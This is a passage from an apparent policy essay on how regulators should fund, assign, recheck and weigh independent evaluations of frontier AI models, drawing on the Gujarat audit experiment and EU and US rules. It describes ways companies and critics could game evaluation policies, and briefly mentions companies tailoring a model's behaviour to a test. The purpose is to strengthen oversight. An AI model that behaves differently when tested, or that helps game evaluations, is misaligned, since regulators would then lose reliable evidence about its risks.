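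A fund like this would stop a company from dropping an evaluator for a harsh report, but the fund's administrators could still favour lenient evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, and want its administrators to take advice from companies. Administrators who depend on the companies' contributions might avoid the toughest evaluators without anyone asking them to. The fund could prevent this by excluding evaluators who lack the skills or have a conflict of interest, then choosing randomly among the rest. Random assignment would also make house effects easier to measure, since the companies with the safest models could not all choose the same evaluator.

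Evaluating AI takes longer to learn than measuring smoke. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to get to know a client, as AI evaluators clearly do. But the auditors in the Gujarat experiment had mainly commercial motives, so we can learn little from it about evaluators whose bias comes from their convictions. Central payment would also change little for METR, which needs the companies to give it access, not money. A fund can't guarantee that access unless the companies agree to it or the law requires it.

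Several embedded evaluators could check one another's work. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to embed more than one organisation and encourage them to report where they differ from one another and from the company's own staff. It also asks for prompt, unfiltered access to the company's board. But if one organisation studies biological weapons and another studies monitoring, they will have little to disagree about. A company could instead have each evaluator repeat a random fifth of another's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

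Repeating a test is in some ways easier with AI than with pollution. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a second laboratory can test the same version of a model if the company has kept it. Rechecks deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If laboratories recheck a fifth of results and always detect cheating when they do, an evaluator who expects to gain €1 million from a false report must expect to lose more than €5 million when caught. For most evaluators, a loss that large would have to come from losing future work.

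Copying Gujarat's accuracy bonus for AI evaluations would be risky. The colleges measured pollution with the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and the researchers could reasonably treat the colleges' readings as the truth. In AI evaluation, the second evaluator may be the one that is worse at eliciting a model's abilities. A bonus for matching its result would then reward the first evaluator for missing the same abilities, and would encourage herding. Penalising evaluators for misreporting what they did, which a recheck of the logs can establish, would be safer than penalising them for getting a different score.

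The Gujarat reforms targeted false reporting. When evaluators instead disagree honestly about how to run a test, they can design one together. In the example, the company reported 30% and the advocacy group 62%. If there were 100 tasks, the group counted successes on at least 32 that the company did not. The two could agree on the tools, the time limit and what counts as finishing a task, then rerun only the disputed tasks and have a third party mark the results. Each side should write down beforehand which result would change its mind, because otherwise the loser can find fault with the test afterwards.

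### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Repeat tests and central funds are expensive, and not every model justifies them. The test in the table was worth €62 million because a mistake could cost €2 billion. If acting cost €1 million and the loss were €20 million, the same test would be worth only €620,000, far less than a €12 million fee. Regulators should therefore save the most expensive tests for models that are close to a threshold and could do great harm.

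A shortage of experts may be harder to overcome. Gujarat already had dozens of certified audit firms. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but had no such system, and neither adopted it. In AI, many of the people with the right skills work for the companies under evaluation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) suggests letting experts come straight from AI companies to work on official European Union evaluations until August 2028, if they give up their current ties. Stricter limits on past ties would apply after that. This would provide skilled evaluators sooner, but some would be judging their recent colleagues.

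Companies may also object to showing secrets to outsiders they didn't choose, especially a group with links to a rival. The objection is reasonable, because random assignment takes away their simplest protection, choosing an evaluator they trust. A regulator can let a company object to a particular evaluator for stated reasons, as long as the regulator makes the final decision.

### What current rules say

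The EU has gone furthest in writing down such rules. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. Koivula and Tlaie write that the code describes when companies need an independent assessment.

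When the European Commission evaluates a model itself, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting systems, including everything the company's employees can see. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This makes it harder for the company to tailor the model's behaviour to the test.

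When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider shared ownership, management and resources, as well as contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. It can choose experts from a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel directly, and it does not have to draw lots.

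Uuk compared an earlier draft with the rules of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years at its experts' jobs in industry, and the European Food Safety Authority looks back five years at a wide range of interests. Both publish their experts' declarations. The final text improves on the draft, which did not require declarations. Uuk also wanted experts to wait 12 months after an evaluation before joining an AI company, but the final article on independence has no such rule.

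The EU's AI Office is developing a scoring system for the outside evaluators that companies choose themselves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says the system would grade evaluators on their qualifications and on their managerial, financial and operational independence from the company. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and some asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The office picked participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some may be helping to shape the criteria on which they will later be graded.

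The rules on embedded evaluators are less developed. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026 for a workshop in January, asks who should grade these evaluators, how long a company may delay publication, and whether reports should say if redacted material affects the conclusions. It also brings up rotation and cooling-off periods.

The EU regulation's chapter on evaluations covers access and the choice of experts but doesn't say how to weigh conflicting results. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the company has broken the AI Act. A 10% chance of great harm might justify action under the decision rule and still not meet the second condition.

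American rules are looser and harder to inspect. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that it has become a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how officials treat conflicts of interest or results that disagree.

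### A written weighting policy and how to game it

A regulator that has to choose between conflicting results should publish its policy before it needs to use it. Besides the statistical plan for combining scores, the policy should state:

1. the estimated cost of acting, the loss avoided, and the chance of danger at which the regulator will act
2. whether a model stays in use while testing continues, and the date by which the regulator will decide
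3. what every evaluator must disclose before its result counts
4. how to count several evaluators with the same funder
5. when the regulator will order a new test, how it will assign the evaluator, and what share of results it will recheck
6. who may change the policy, and how they must explain the change.

The third item should apply to everyone, including the regulator's own testers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out reporting principles for companies, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers alike.

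Companies and their critics will both look for weaknesses in such a policy. The simplest trick is to report results just on the favorable side of the threshold, as Gujarat's auditors did. If twelve of twenty reports put the risk between 4% and 5% and none puts it between 5% and 6%, the regulator should recheck the twelve.

A company could also lower the average by paying for extra evaluations. The four original scores average 44% with equal weights. If the company hired four more contractors and each reported 36%, the average would fall to 40%. Counting the company's five contractors as one source would keep it at 44%.

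Critics can exploit the rule too, because they only have to push the chance that the true value is above the threshold past 5%. If the advocacy group reported 82% instead of 62%, the corrected estimate would rise from 41.7% to 44.0%, still well below the threshold. But the chance that the true value is above it would rise from 2% to about 7%, and the regulator would hold the model back. The policy should therefore require logs from anyone whose score could change the decision, and the regulator should read them before acting on an outlying result.

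Fixed time limits are also easy to plan around. If a regulator checks only the last 12 months for contracts, a company can end a consultant's contract 13 months before it expects an evaluation. The EU's wording, "at least", lets the Commission look further back. A company whose model is already on sale may keep asking for more tests, because every delay earns it money. A deadline stops this if the regulator is prepared to decide on the evidence it has.

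Keeping the whole policy secret would make it harder to game, but would also let officials change the weights after seeing the results. A regulator can publish the rules without making every check predictable. In Gujarat, the auditors knew that the colleges would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones. An AI regulator could likewise publish its formula and recheck rate, and draw lots for the evaluator and the tasks only after the company has submitted its own results.
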